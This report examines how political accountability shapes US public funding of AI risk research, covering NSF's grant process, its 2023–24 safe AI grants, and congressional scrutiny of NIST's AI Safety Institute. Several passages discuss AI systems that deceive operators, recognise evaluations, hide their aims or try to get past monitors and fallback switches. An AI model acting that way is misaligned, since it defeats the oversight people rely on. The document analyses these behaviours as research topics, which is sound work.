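# How political accountability shapes which AI risks public research money can target

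## How public research money answers to legislators, records laws and parties

Governments fund research that companies have little reason to fund, often through agencies that give money to scientists outside government. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) does this for nearly every field of science and engineering and is the main public funder of academic computer science. Such an agency is politically accountable, meaning it must justify its spending to legislators, ministers, auditors and the public, who can punish it. A private foundation answers to hardly anyone besides its own board and the tax authorities.

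Some of the public money goes to research on the dangers of artificial intelligence, which range from unfair hiring software to human extinction. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers or operators did not intend, and loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, which can lead to catastrophe, but a person could also do enormous damage with a perfectly obedient system.

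Research on the most extreme AI risks can sound strange in a legislative hearing, so it matters a good deal whether an agency announces and defends research as "safe", "trustworthy", "responsible" or "secure". To see whether money under such labels still pays for work on catastrophic risk, we can start with the people who read the labels.

### One grant, step by step

Suppose a university group wants three years of funding to find out whether an AI system behaves differently when it can tell that its operators are watching. Different people can stop or punish the project at each step.

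| Step | Who can object | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising law | Congress and the president | Change the agency's mission, add duties, give a division a legal charter or leave it without one |
| Budget justification | The White House and its budget office | Cut the request or drop a topic before Congress sees it |
| Appropriation | The appropriations committees, then both chambers | Reduce the money, forbid a use of it, attach instructions |
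| Solicitation (the public call for proposals) | Agency leaders and policy staff | Delay, rewrite or withdraw the call |
| Review | Outside experts, programme staff, the grants office | Score the proposal down or decline it |
| Award abstract (the short public description) | Anyone who reads it | Complain, ridicule, demand an explanation |
| Later oversight | Auditors, committees, people who file records requests, agency heads | Audit, hold hearings, publish documents, end the grant, remove officials |

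The group's work fits easily within NSF's authorising law. Congress created NSF in 1950 to "promote the progress of science" and to advance national health, prosperity and welfare, a phrase that NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* (2024) still quotes and that covers nearly anything. But an authorisation only permits spending. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) reports that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised roughly $81 billion for NSF over five years but provided almost none of the money itself. Widder, a long-time advocate for the agency, argues that each such law still turned part of NSF's discretion into an obligation, whether or not the money came. Having a charter in law doesn't guarantee a directorate's budget either. The White House request for the 2027 fiscal year would cut NSF's technology directorate, which has a charter,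 by 43 percent and close the social science directorate, which has none.

NSF also has to explain its budget request to Congress every year. For the 2026 fiscal year (October 2025 to September 2026), the budget chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requests $655.23 million, compared with $635.65 million in 2024. The chapter starts from the White House executive order on American leadership in AI. It promises research on the explainability and robustness of AI-based decisions, on AI and cybersecurity, and on software for reliable AI programs, alongside robotics, computer chips and farming. It does not use the words "safety", "trustworthy" or "risk". The invented project could probably fit under "robustness", but a reader of the chapter would not guess that NSF might fund it.

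The same request would have cut NSF as a whole by 57 percent, so work labelled AI was protected. But the computing directorate's AI funding fell from $342.18 million to $284.54 million, while biology's rose from $20 million to $50 million and that of the geoscience programmes from $1.95 million to $24 million. NSF notes that the sums may overlap with other topics. The total counts projects tagged as AI, so a biology project can be added to it without any change in the research. Some of the growth may be new research and some may be existing research relabelled, and the table doesn't show how much of each there is.

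Congress then decides what to appropriate, and it often ignores the request. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026. For 2027 the president asked for $3.96 billion and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $7.0 billion, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, a lobby for the social sciences. In the report accompanying the bill, the committee "directs" NSF to prioritise research that serves national security, including AI, and "encourages" it to support research on what AI means for society. Report language does not bind an agency as a statute does, but agencies mostly follow it, because the same committee writes next year's budget. The difference between the two verbs shows officials that Congress is likely to favour AI research labelled as national security over AI research labelled as social.

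Next, NSF publishes a solicitation describing what it will fund. The Division of Institution and Award Support clears each solicitation before release, according to Texas A&M's *CPRA NSF Study Guide* (2025), a text for university grant administrators. The same division monitors awards and resolves audits, which gives it a reason to prefer wording that nobody will question.

NSF's (2023) chart for applicants shows about 90 days for writing a proposal and six months between its receipt and the division director's decision. Outside experts advise on the proposal, a programme officer recommends whether to fund it, and the director decides whether to concur. The grants office then takes another 30 days and may still decline a recommended project because of its business, financial or policy implications. NSF's figures for 2025, as reproduced by Monmouth University, show 43,532 proposals and 8,377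 new awards, a success rate of 19 percent. At that rate, one reviewer's mild doubt can be enough to stop the hypothetical project, even if nobody has a political motive to reject it.

An executive order of August 2025 told agencies to name a "senior appointee" for grant decisions, a change that Seger (2025) reported with disapproval in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*. In May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, proposed to write this role into regulation. Under OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), appointees would check every selected proposal before the award and ensure that discretionary grants advance the president's policy priorities. AAAAI's *Discussion Guide*, written for allergy specialists, quotes the requirement that proposals be "consistent with applicable law, Federal agency priorities,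 and the national interest".

The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments (Song, 2026, *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*). Congress then blocked the rule until 11 December in a stopgap funding law that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, 2026, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*). NSF had already drafted a new grant guide that matched OMB's proposal (Cobb, 2026, *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*). In November, NSF dropped its plans to make grants easier to cancel and to restrict spending on publication costs (Knott, 2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*). *Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026), a newsletter that campaigns against the rule, reports that some other agencies went ahead regardless. In early December, none of the pending funding bills extended the block.

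### What the 2017 law asks of an award abstract

If the invented project gets through all these steps, NSF publishes an award abstract. Congress regulated that text in the *American Innovation and Competitiveness Act* of 2017. The act does not set a "national interest" test for each grant, and the two passages that use the phrase create no duty. One is a "sense of Congress" that NSF should use its ordinary review criteria to assure that its activities are in the national interest. The other is a finding that NSF should commit to communicating clearly to the public about the national interest of each grant.

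The binding provisions require NSF's director to issue guidance that every public notice of a funded project must justify the spending. The notice must describe how the project reflects NSF's 1950 mission and meets the two review criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts. It must also identify the research goals in terms that both technical and non-technical readers can understand. If NSF changes its merit review, the director must report the change to Congress within 30 days.

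None of this prevents research on catastrophic risk. The act lists the public's health and welfare and the national defence among the goals that count as broader impacts, and a project on preventing mass deaths could claim both. The demand for plain language is more awkward. A hostile reader will ignore an abstract on "robust inference under distributional shift", but can put a clear statement that an AI might deceive its operators and escape their control straight into a press release. In 2017, NSF had to explain the "national interest" to the public after expert review, whereas OMB's 2026 proposal would make it a condition that a political appointee applies before the money is released.

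### After the award

Committee staff can search grant abstracts by keyword, and committee reports can then be used to justify rules. OMB justified its 2026 proposal partly by citing a 2024 Senate Commerce Committee report that counted more than $2 billion in NSF grants as "questionable" because of their politics. Abstracts that scientists had written to satisfy one Congress thus helped to justify a proposed regulation two years after the report.

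Records laws can also expose political involvement in grant decisions. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's documents, and in October 2026 a group that often sues the Trump administration obtained messages from inside NSF. In one, from May 2025, Zachary Terrell, an affiliate of the White House's cost-cutting team, DOGE, told a colleague that the White House had just sent over a list of "misinformation related grants" to end. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) adds that Terrell also used a list from the Florida governor's office. In July 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a House committee that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. After the messages came out, Democrats on the committee accused Kratsios of misleading them, and the White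 House replied that he had spoken only for the science office. Officials had blacked out the list itself, so the records show that a list was sent but not which grants were on it.

Politicians can also punish people instead of projects. In April 2026 the White House fired the entire National Science Board, which governs NSF. Widder traces the firing to 2012, when Congress gave up Senate confirmation of the board's members. The Senate still confirms the director. In November the Republican chair of its health committee cancelled the vote on the president's nominee, Jim O'Neill, over O'Neill's record at another agency. The American Institute of Physics expects the decision to fall to the next Senate, which Democrats will lead (*The Week of Nov 23, 2026*, 2026). The majority that oversees the invented three-year project can change after two years.

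### Why officials watch the words

Political scientists describe such chains with the principal-agent model. A principal who cannot do something alone hires an agent, who knows more about the work and may have different goals. David Guston, who applied the model to American science policy in the 1990s, described the politicians' problem as checking the integrity and productivity of work they cannot judge themselves. The problem occurs twice at NSF, because Congress delegates to the agency, which delegates to scientists.

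A principal, such as a legislature, can pay for results or monitor the work. Paying for results is impractical when they take fifteen years, and monitoring is limited to what the principal can read, which means titles, abstracts and audit findings. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress prefers "fire alarms" to "police patrols", meaning that it lets outsiders look for trouble and acts when somebody complains. Public abstracts and open records make it easy for outsiders to find embarrassing words but hard to recognize mediocre science.

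Blame avoidance explains what this does to the agent. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians work harder to escape blame than to earn credit, because voters notice losses more than gains. Officials under those politicians fear a visible scandal more than they value an unseen success. A small piece of arithmetic makes the point. Suppose a project has a probability *q* of a success worth *V* to the public, and the official who approves it collects a share *c* of that value as credit. It also has a probability *p* of turning into a scandal that costs the official *B*. A purely self-protective official approves it only if

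*q* × *c* × *V* > *p* × *B*

*c* is small for most basic research and close to zero for research that prevents a catastrophe, where success means that nothing happened and nobody can show that the grant helped. With the made-up values *q* = 0.05, *V* = 1,000, *c* = 0.01, *p* = 0.02 and *B* = 100, the public expects a gain of 50 from the project, but the official expects a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 2, and says no. If a duller label cuts the chance of scandal to 0.002, the official's expected loss drops to 0.2 and the official says yes to the same research.

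So an agency can have a motive to change its wording even when nobody in it or above it objects to the research. The model leaves out a lot, though. Many programme officers care about the science and will take some risk for it. Agencies can also be blamed for inaction. If voters came to expect an AI disaster, an agency that had funded nothing on the subject would risk a scandal too, and the balance of risks would start to favour funding the research.

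### For and against

The simplest argument for accountability is that the money belongs to the public. Scientists who review one another's proposals have interests of their own, and even opponents of the OMB rule concede that the system needs improvement. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) agreed in its comment on the rule that agencies should improve transparency, fairness and public trust. ASTC, an association of science centres, wants NSF grants to show more public benefit. It cites a December 2025 report in which the National Science Board itself called for change, though not at the expense of intellectual merit.

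There is a further, serious argument for political oversight of research on catastrophic risk. Claims about human extinction are hard to test, so a funder with no overseer could back a mistaken theory for years. If private donors supply most of the money, a handful of people decide which dangers count. A public funder at least has to give its reasons to people who do not already agree. Legislators can also protect research, as the appropriations committees did when they rejected the 57 percent cut.

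Critics respond that the current form of accountability replaces judgement with loyalty. E&E News' *Trump targets science in OMB's grants revamp* quotes Elizabeth Ginexi, a programme official at the National Institutes of Health for 22 years, calling the OMB plan "a complete political control apparatus". Political direction also moves money towards favoured subjects. *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More* (Quinn, 2026) describes an administration that funds studies of supposed links between gender dysphoria and violence. An administration that favoured AI risk research could fund it in the same way, and weak projects would be approved along with good ones.

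OMB is right that peer review was always advisory, since programme staff could overrule the experts. The rule would change who overrules them and by what test, and the disagreement seems to be about that change. Congress decides in public how much to spend on AI, and its members can lose votes over it. Choosing individual grants takes expertise that someone in the White House sending over a list may not have, and in the 2025 case the public learned of the list only after seventeen months and a records request. OMB calls both kinds of decision accountability, but the evidence of harm is mostly about the lists.

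### Three outcomes

Pressure on a label can lead to relabelling, drift or exclusion. In relabelling, the label changes but the research stays the same. The invented project becomes "evaluation of AI systems for security settings", and the group runs the experiments it had always planned. In drift, the label changes and then so does what scientists study. Reviewers score the next round of proposals for their value to security, and the group moves from studying systems that deceive their operators to studying how outsiders trick those systems, which is useful work on a different problem. In exclusion, the funder does not pay for the work at all.

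Relabelling, drift and exclusion also differ in how easily they can be documented. Comparing an abstract with the papers that follow reveals relabelling. Detecting drift requires a comparison over time, and a field that has simply moved on can easily look like drift. Exclusion is the hardest to document because NSF does not publish the proposals it declines. It declined about 35,000 in 2025, and that figure leaves out scientists who censored themselves and never applied.

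### Four questions for a funded project

Four questions, developed for this report, help tell these outcomes apart in the cases that follow. Nobody has tested whether two readers would give the same answers.

- *Which harm does it name?* "Unfair loan decisions", "crashes of self-driving cars" and "loss of control" are all AI risks, and only the last belongs to the far end of the range. Many abstracts name no harm.
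- *Which systems does it study?* A method for a fixed image classifier may tell us little about a general-purpose model that plans, writes code and acts on its own.
- *Would its result hold if the AI system were itself the source of danger?* Most reliability research assumes that a system fails by accident or because an outsider attacks it. A misaligned system might pass a test because it recognised the test, and then a clean result would prove very little.
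- *What counts as success?* Higher accuracy on noisy data is one kind of success, and so is a product that a company adopts. A reliable way to catch a system hiding its aims is another, and it is the one the invented project is after.

A project can do badly on all four questions and still be good science. The answers can also mislead, because applicants write abstracts with the overseers in mind. A group that cares about extinction may have deliberately left the word out, or a group may have added "safety" only because the funder asked for it. Published papers, where they exist, are better evidence than the abstract.

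## The National Science Foundation's safe AI grants of 2023 and 2024

On 27 February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on the safety of AI systems that learn from data. The solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years and named two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, advises donors on where to give and has long ranked an AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing dangers. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

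Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million, which NSF would pass on to researchers. If that sum counts towards the $20 million, a quarter of the money came from donors who don't answer to a legislature. Open Philanthropy's staff described the aim as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, wording NSF could have used, but they filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". The public and private funders therefore labelled the same research differently, which makes the programme useful for studying the effect of political accountability.

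NSF planned up to five small awards of at most $800,000 each and four large ones of at most $1.5 million each at each of two deadlines, for a total of up to $10 million a year. It barred employees of both donors from taking part in proposals, even as unpaid collaborators.

### Which hazards NSF named

NSF gave four examples of behaviour that developers must prevent. Two of them, prediction errors and system crashes, are easy to notice. NSF called the other two silent failures. A system may report high confidence about data unlike anything it trained on, or it may end up "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment without using the word. NSF also invited methods for taking a trained model apart and interpreting its internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss, which is much the same research that someone worried about a model hiding its aims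 would ask for.

NSF did not mention extinction, catastrophe, loss of control, deception or weapons in the introduction or the programme description. The closest terms it used were "tail risks", meaning rare and extreme events, and "unknown unknowns". Its example settings were health care, criminal justice, finance and machines such as vehicles. The programme also covered "foundational learning-based systems" with many later uses, which made large language models eligible.

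NSF excluded proposals that made a system safer mainly by improving its scores on standard tasks, as well as research on defending systems against adversaries.

The required format mattered as much as the list of hazards. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their system from end to end, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would check it by simulation or on a real system. If a proposal lacked these sections, NSF returned it unread. A researcher can easily specify that a drone must not hit the ceiling and test this by flying it, but it is much harder to specify and test that humanity keeps control of its machines. The invented project from the previous section, on whether an AI system behaves differently when it can tell that its operators are watching, would have fitted quite well, since it studies an unintended objective and can be carried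 out on a real model. So the solicitation allowed some research on misalignment, provided the applicant could define something to measure.

### Why a federal plan could mention existential risk

Three days before the first deadline, a committee of federal agencies that includes NSF published the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan: 2023 Update*. The committee wrote in the chapter on safety and security that long-term risks remain, including the "existential risk" that would come with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work), whether people reach it through self-modifying AI or by other means.

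Timing explains a little of the difference, because NSF wrote its solicitation before the plan came out. But the first version of the plan, in 2016, already discussed AI that rewrites its own software, and called for research on keeping such systems aligned with their designers' goals and on confining them during evaluation. NSF's staff could have borrowed from that version.

A better explanation is that the documents do different things. The strategic plan spends no money and names no professor, and its sentence about existential risk creates no duty for any agency, so nobody can point to a grant and ask what taxpayers got for it. A solicitation leads to awards, each with an abstract, a dollar figure and a university in some legislator's district. The blame arithmetic in the previous section predicts that officials will use bolder words where no particular grant can embarrass them, and these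 documents fit that prediction.

The ordinary needs of peer review explain NSF's omission of existential risk as well as political caution does. Reviewers have to score proposals against whatever the solicitation names. If NSF had named existential risk, a panel would have had to judge whether a three-year project lowers the chance of human extinction, with nothing to measure. The donors' behaviour supports this reading. Open Philanthropy faced no hostile committee, yet its description of the grant mentioned only guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. The larger worry appears in the name of the category under which it filed the grant. Without NSF's drafts or its messages to the donors, we cannot separate the two explanations. I put more weight on peer review, since NSF did include unintended objectives and could easily have left them out.

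### What NSF paid for

Later in 2023 NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million, two more than it had expected to fund. Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, called safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI". A second round of awards began in October 2024.

The grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. The meeting's programme, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by the funded investigators. Nine of the talks match no project on the 2023 list, so they probably cover projects from the second round.

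NSF's programme page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* is now marked "Archived". This is weak evidence of political hostility, because NSF had only ever offered money for two fiscal years, and both had passed. The awards kept running, some of them until September 2027.

Two of the 2024 abstracts appear on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled machines. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a Georgia Tech project on control methods, and the other abstract describes a Purdue project on testing self-driving cars. With NSF's summaries of the 11 earlier projects, we can apply the four questions to 13 projects.

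| Question | Answers across the 13 projects |
|---|---|
| Which harm does it name? | Failure in general: 8. Road accidents or vehicle failures: 3. Bias and discrimination: 1. AI straying from its intended behaviour: 1. Mass deaths, loss of control or extinction: 0 |
| Which systems does it study? | Vehicles, robots, power grids and other physical systems: 9. Generative AI: 2. Learning algorithms in general: 2 |
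| Would its result hold if the AI were itself the danger? | Possibly, within narrow limits: 5. Probably not: 8 |
| What counts as success? | A guarantee or a verified limit: 6. A monitor or fallback that works during operation: 4. Stress tests that find failures beforehand: 3. Catching a system that hides its aims: 0 |

The third row takes the most judgement, and another reader could classify two or three projects differently. The five projects marked "possibly" propose either a proof about the system's outputs or an outside check that can overrule the system. In one of them, at Illinois and South Carolina, a learned controller drives the vehicle until it is close to breaking a safety limit, and then a simpler controller with stronger guarantees takes over (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025, *DeSimplex*). The switch depends on what the vehicle is doing and not on why, so it would also work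 on a controller with bad aims, as long as the controller could not tamper with the switch.

Wisconsin's project is one of the eight. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a model trained on driving scenes that labels an unfamiliar object a billboard with 95 percent confidence and predicts that it is safe to drive on. The investigators want systems that detect when an input is unlike their training data. Such errors are a real danger on the road, but a misaligned system could cause harm without misidentifying anything, and a detector of unfamiliar data might not flag its harmful actions.

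Harvard's award comes closest to the far end of the range. Its title, *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, is the only one of the 13 to mention the long term, and in its summary NSF promises checks and fail-safes that keep systems like ChatGPT from straying from their intended behaviour. At the 2025 meeting, though, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke on why strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is a hidden pattern that marks text or images as made by AI, so the talk was about tracing what AI produces rather than controlling it. Judging by their titles, Daniel Brown's talk on learning safe rewards under uncertainty and Sandhya Saisubramanian's on aligning the norms of agents and humans did deal with the gap between what people want and what a system pursues.

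Abstracts are also weaker evidence than they look, because applicants copy from the solicitation. The Georgia Tech abstract repeats NSF's sentence about testing systems "pointwise with respect to a fixed test set" almost word for word, but changes "high-stakes" environments to "complex" ones. The abstract's apparent concern about extreme events came from NSF. If NSF had put "loss of control" in the solicitation, some of the same control theorists would probably have put it in their abstracts.

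Publicity can also obscure what a grant studies. The GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* carefully describes one Pennsylvania award, in which engineers first design a system to withstand the uncertainties they can foresee and then monitor it for the rest once it is running. But when the lab announced a sister award on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), its article opened with ChatGPT, errors and plagiarism, although that award's investigators work on robots.

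### One award worked through

*Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a 2023 project at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and Augusta University, aimed to protect self-driving machines from accidents such as collisions with "other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians", according to its abstract. Augusta's share was $270,913, for three years ending on 30 November 2026.

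The method answers two questions about a neural network: whether it can ever do something unsafe, and if so, how likely that is. It starts from the set of inputs the network might receive. Hoang-Dung Tran, who leads the project from Nebraska, had worked with colleagues on a compact way to write such a set, which they call a star:

*x* = *c* + *V*α, where *C*α ≤ *d*

Here *c* is the centre of the set, the columns of *V* are the directions in which inputs can vary, and the inequality limits how far they can vary. In a probabilistic star, the coefficients α also follow a bell curve, so some inputs are more likely than others. A layer of a neural network multiplies and shifts its input, which turns one star into another. It then often replaces negative values with zero, which splits a star into pieces that are also stars. The software follows these pieces through every layer to find the outputs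 the network can produce.

A made-up example shows both answers. Suppose a tiny network sets a car's speed from the measured gap *g* to the car ahead, in metres, by the rule

speed = max(0, 0.5 × (*g* − 4))

The gap lies between 8 and 12 metres, and any speed above 3.5 metres per second is unsafe. The possible speeds run from 2 to 4 metres per second, so a yes-or-no check finds the network unsafe. The unsafe speeds occur only when the gap is above 11 metres. If gaps follow a bell curve around 10 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, that happens about 2.3 percent of the time. An engineer can use that figure to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

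The project extends this to behaviour over time with a new specification language that lets engineers write requirements such as "after braking, the car stays slow until the pedestrian has passed". The investigators planned to test the tools on F1Tenth, a fleet of real one-tenth-scale self-driving cars. In his progress slides, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, Xiang (2025) reported work on smaller and compressed networks that are easier to verify, so the group was partly changing the networks to suit the checking tools.

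On the first, second and fourth questions, the project names road accidents, studies small controllers in vehicles, and counts a verified answer as success. On the third, a proof about a network's outputs does not depend on the network's motives, so if the proof shows that no input in the set produces an unsafe speed, even a scheming network could not produce one from those inputs. But someone must first define "unsafe" as a condition on the outputs. This is possible for speed, but nobody has a formula that separates honest advice from manipulation in a language model's words.

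In the abstract, the investigators promised to give priority to students from underrepresented minorities. That wording carried more political risk than anything about AI, since it suited one administration and became a liability under the next. The abstract also mentions the partnership with Open Philanthropy, while the Georgia Tech abstract of 2024 does not. Two abstracts are too few to show that NSF stopped mentioning the donor.

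### Does reliability research help against extreme risks?

Supporters of programmes like this one argue that the same research serves everyday and extreme risks. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) laid much of the groundwork by treating robustness to rare events, monitoring and alignment as parts of a single field. Supporters reason that an AI catastrophe would require a system to act outside its designers' intentions while nobody noticed or stopped it in time. In their view, engineers practise noticing and stopping such failures on self-driving cars, where mistakes do less harm. Because these skills take years to build, supporters think it makes sense to start with cases where researchers can measure progress, and they welcome an uncontroversial label if it pays for the work.

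In the grantees' own report, *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) add an economic reason for public money. They argue that companies give safety less attention because it is hard to turn into profit. This is most convincing for harms to people who are not customers. A car company, by contrast, already has a strong reason to avoid crashes, which can harm its own customers.

The weak step in the argument is the claim that ordinary failures and misaligned systems can be detected and stopped in the same way. A misaligned system might try to get past its monitor, unlike a self-driving car that fails in fog, which makes the system more like an intruder than a faulty part. Computer security deals with opponents of that kind, but NSF had ruled research on adversaries out of scope, perhaps because it funds security elsewhere. The programme therefore excluded the branch of reliability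 research most similar to the extreme case.

Alur and colleagues report that formal verification also scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. Most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, formal methods and the study of computer-controlled machines, so the workshop brought in language-model researchers. Even then, participants who discussed "avoiding catastrophic failures" gave examples such as a fleet of vehicles that all make the same bad decision. They discussed AI agents mainly as targets for attackers.

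A different objection is that much "safety" work tracks general capability, so money for safety partly pays for progress that companies would make anyway. Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of models' results on standard ability tests into a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark rose with that score. Several popular benchmarks, including ones for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics, rose so closely with capability that they mostly measured it. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) did not rise with capability in this way. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more. Calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, rose with capability when the measure also rewarded correct answers,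 but not when it isolated calibration.

NSF had anticipated the objection by 17 months when it excluded projects whose safety gains came mainly from better performance, but such a rule is harder to enforce than to write. At the 2025 meeting, *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) presented a way to teach robots long tasks and listed the generation of safety constraints as future work. *Efficient Model Editing for Safe Information Localization and Stitching* (Zhao, 2025) began with a technique for giving one model several skills, which subtracts a model's original parameters from those it has after training on a task and adds the difference to another copy. The same arithmetic can be reversed to remove an unwanted skill, so the technique can serve both performance and safety. These were short talks partway through multi-year awards, and it would be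 unfair to judge the projects by them, but they show how easily performance and safety work mix.

A safety gain that correlates with capability is still real. If more capable cars hit fewer cyclists, the cyclists are better off. But the correlation weakens the case for spending public money on that gain, because companies will pursue it regardless. The money does more good where capability doesn't help or makes things worse, and later research has found such areas. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest about them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. The best model scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing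 and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Stronger models have appeared since.

Those results matter for the 13 projects because a stress test loses much of its value if the system can recognise it. The three projects built around stress tests study vehicles and power grids, where that problem hardly arises. Outside supervisors and fallback controllers transfer better to systems that recognise tests, because they don't depend on the system being honest. But they do require a short list of forbidden actions and a switch that the AI cannot reach, and both are much easier to arrange in a car than in a model that writes its operators' code.

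## The US AI Safety Institute, from the House letter of 2023 to the loss of "safety" in its name

NSF awarded its safe AI grants through an open competition. In late 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned to pay outside groups for AI safety research, apparently without a competition. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and voluntary technical standards for industry. Under President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, it set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and fund research by outside organisations. The House Science Committee, which oversees both NSF and NIST, objected within seven weeks of the order.

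### The letter of 14 December 2023

Six committee members, three from each party, signed a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Frank Lucas, the Republican chair, and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, led it. The other signers included Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who would sponsor a bill in 2026 to give the institute a permanent basis in law.

They began by applauding NIST for its work on "trustworthy artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. "Trustworthy" was NIST's own label. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies published in January 2023, lists seven qualities of a trustworthy system. Safety is one of them, alongside qualities such as security, privacy and fairness.

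The lawmakers used "AI safety" differently, as the name of a research community whose practices they criticized. In the main passage, published by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2023), they called the community's findings "often self-referential" and short of the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They added that the field disagrees about its own scope, categories and definitions. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) quotes harsher criticism, that outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

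The letter also complained about how NIST planned to award research money. On 2 November, three days after the executive order, NIST told committee staff that it intended to make grants for AI safety research to two outside groups. It had not advertised the grants, and the staff saw no sign of a competition. NIST then did not mention the plan at a public listening session on 17 November or in a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The letter, sent three days after the briefing, asked NIST to explain how it would choose recipients and to hold them to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers.

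The lawmakers gave examples in the footnotes. One was the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and company heads signed the statement, which said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Another was a report on AI and biological attacks by RAND, a policy research organisation, which the lawmakers listed as work that had not gone through academic peer review.

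The statement records an opinion and reports no findings, so it is a fair example of a claim without evidence, although nobody had offered it as research. RAND, by contrast, had run an experiment. It asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone, and experts scored the plans. RAND published the full results in January 2024, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly, which shows that the experiment could produce evidence against its authors' fears. RAND also replied that its report had been through peer review, according to a reworded copy of the Politico article. RAND organises the review of its own reports, whereas a journal's review is independent of the authors, so both descriptions can be true.

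Two unnamed people who knew of the plan told Politico that RAND was one of the two intended recipients. RAND's staff had contributed heavily to the executive order, so it stood to receive money from an institute it had helped to create. That year it had also received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy, NSF's partner in the safe AI programme, for work on AI and biosecurity. The same two people said the committee disliked RAND's growing attention to existential risk. One of them, a policy specialist at a large technology company, argued that the committee cares about measurement and that people who study existential risk have no benchmarks.

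NIST said that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. Its spokesperson would not say whether staff had named RAND in the November briefing.

The objection to the procedure is sound whatever the research is about, because a public agency that picks two recipients in private cannot easily justify its choice. The evidence that the committee also objected to existential risk as a subject is weaker, because it comes from two anonymous people, one of whom worked for a company that NIST might test. The lawmakers asked for better methods and did not ask NIST to avoid any topic. Still, a cautious NIST official who read the footnotes would have learned that research on extinction was likely to draw a complaint. The letter raised the chance of a scandal without increasing the credit NIST would get for a success.

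### Congress had already ordered an assessment of extinction risk

A year earlier, Congress had itself asked for research on the same subject. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence act. The act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome "that would result in human extinction".

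The law requires the secretary of homeland security to report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years, on existential and global catastrophic risk. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and severity. It must list even very unlikely threats and explain the limitations of the estimates. The secretary must consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The department must also coordinate with many officials, including the directors of NSF and NIST.

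Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved by voice vote (*Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022). In its report, the committee named AI as a possible emerging risk if people abuse it, which covers misuse but not misalignment.

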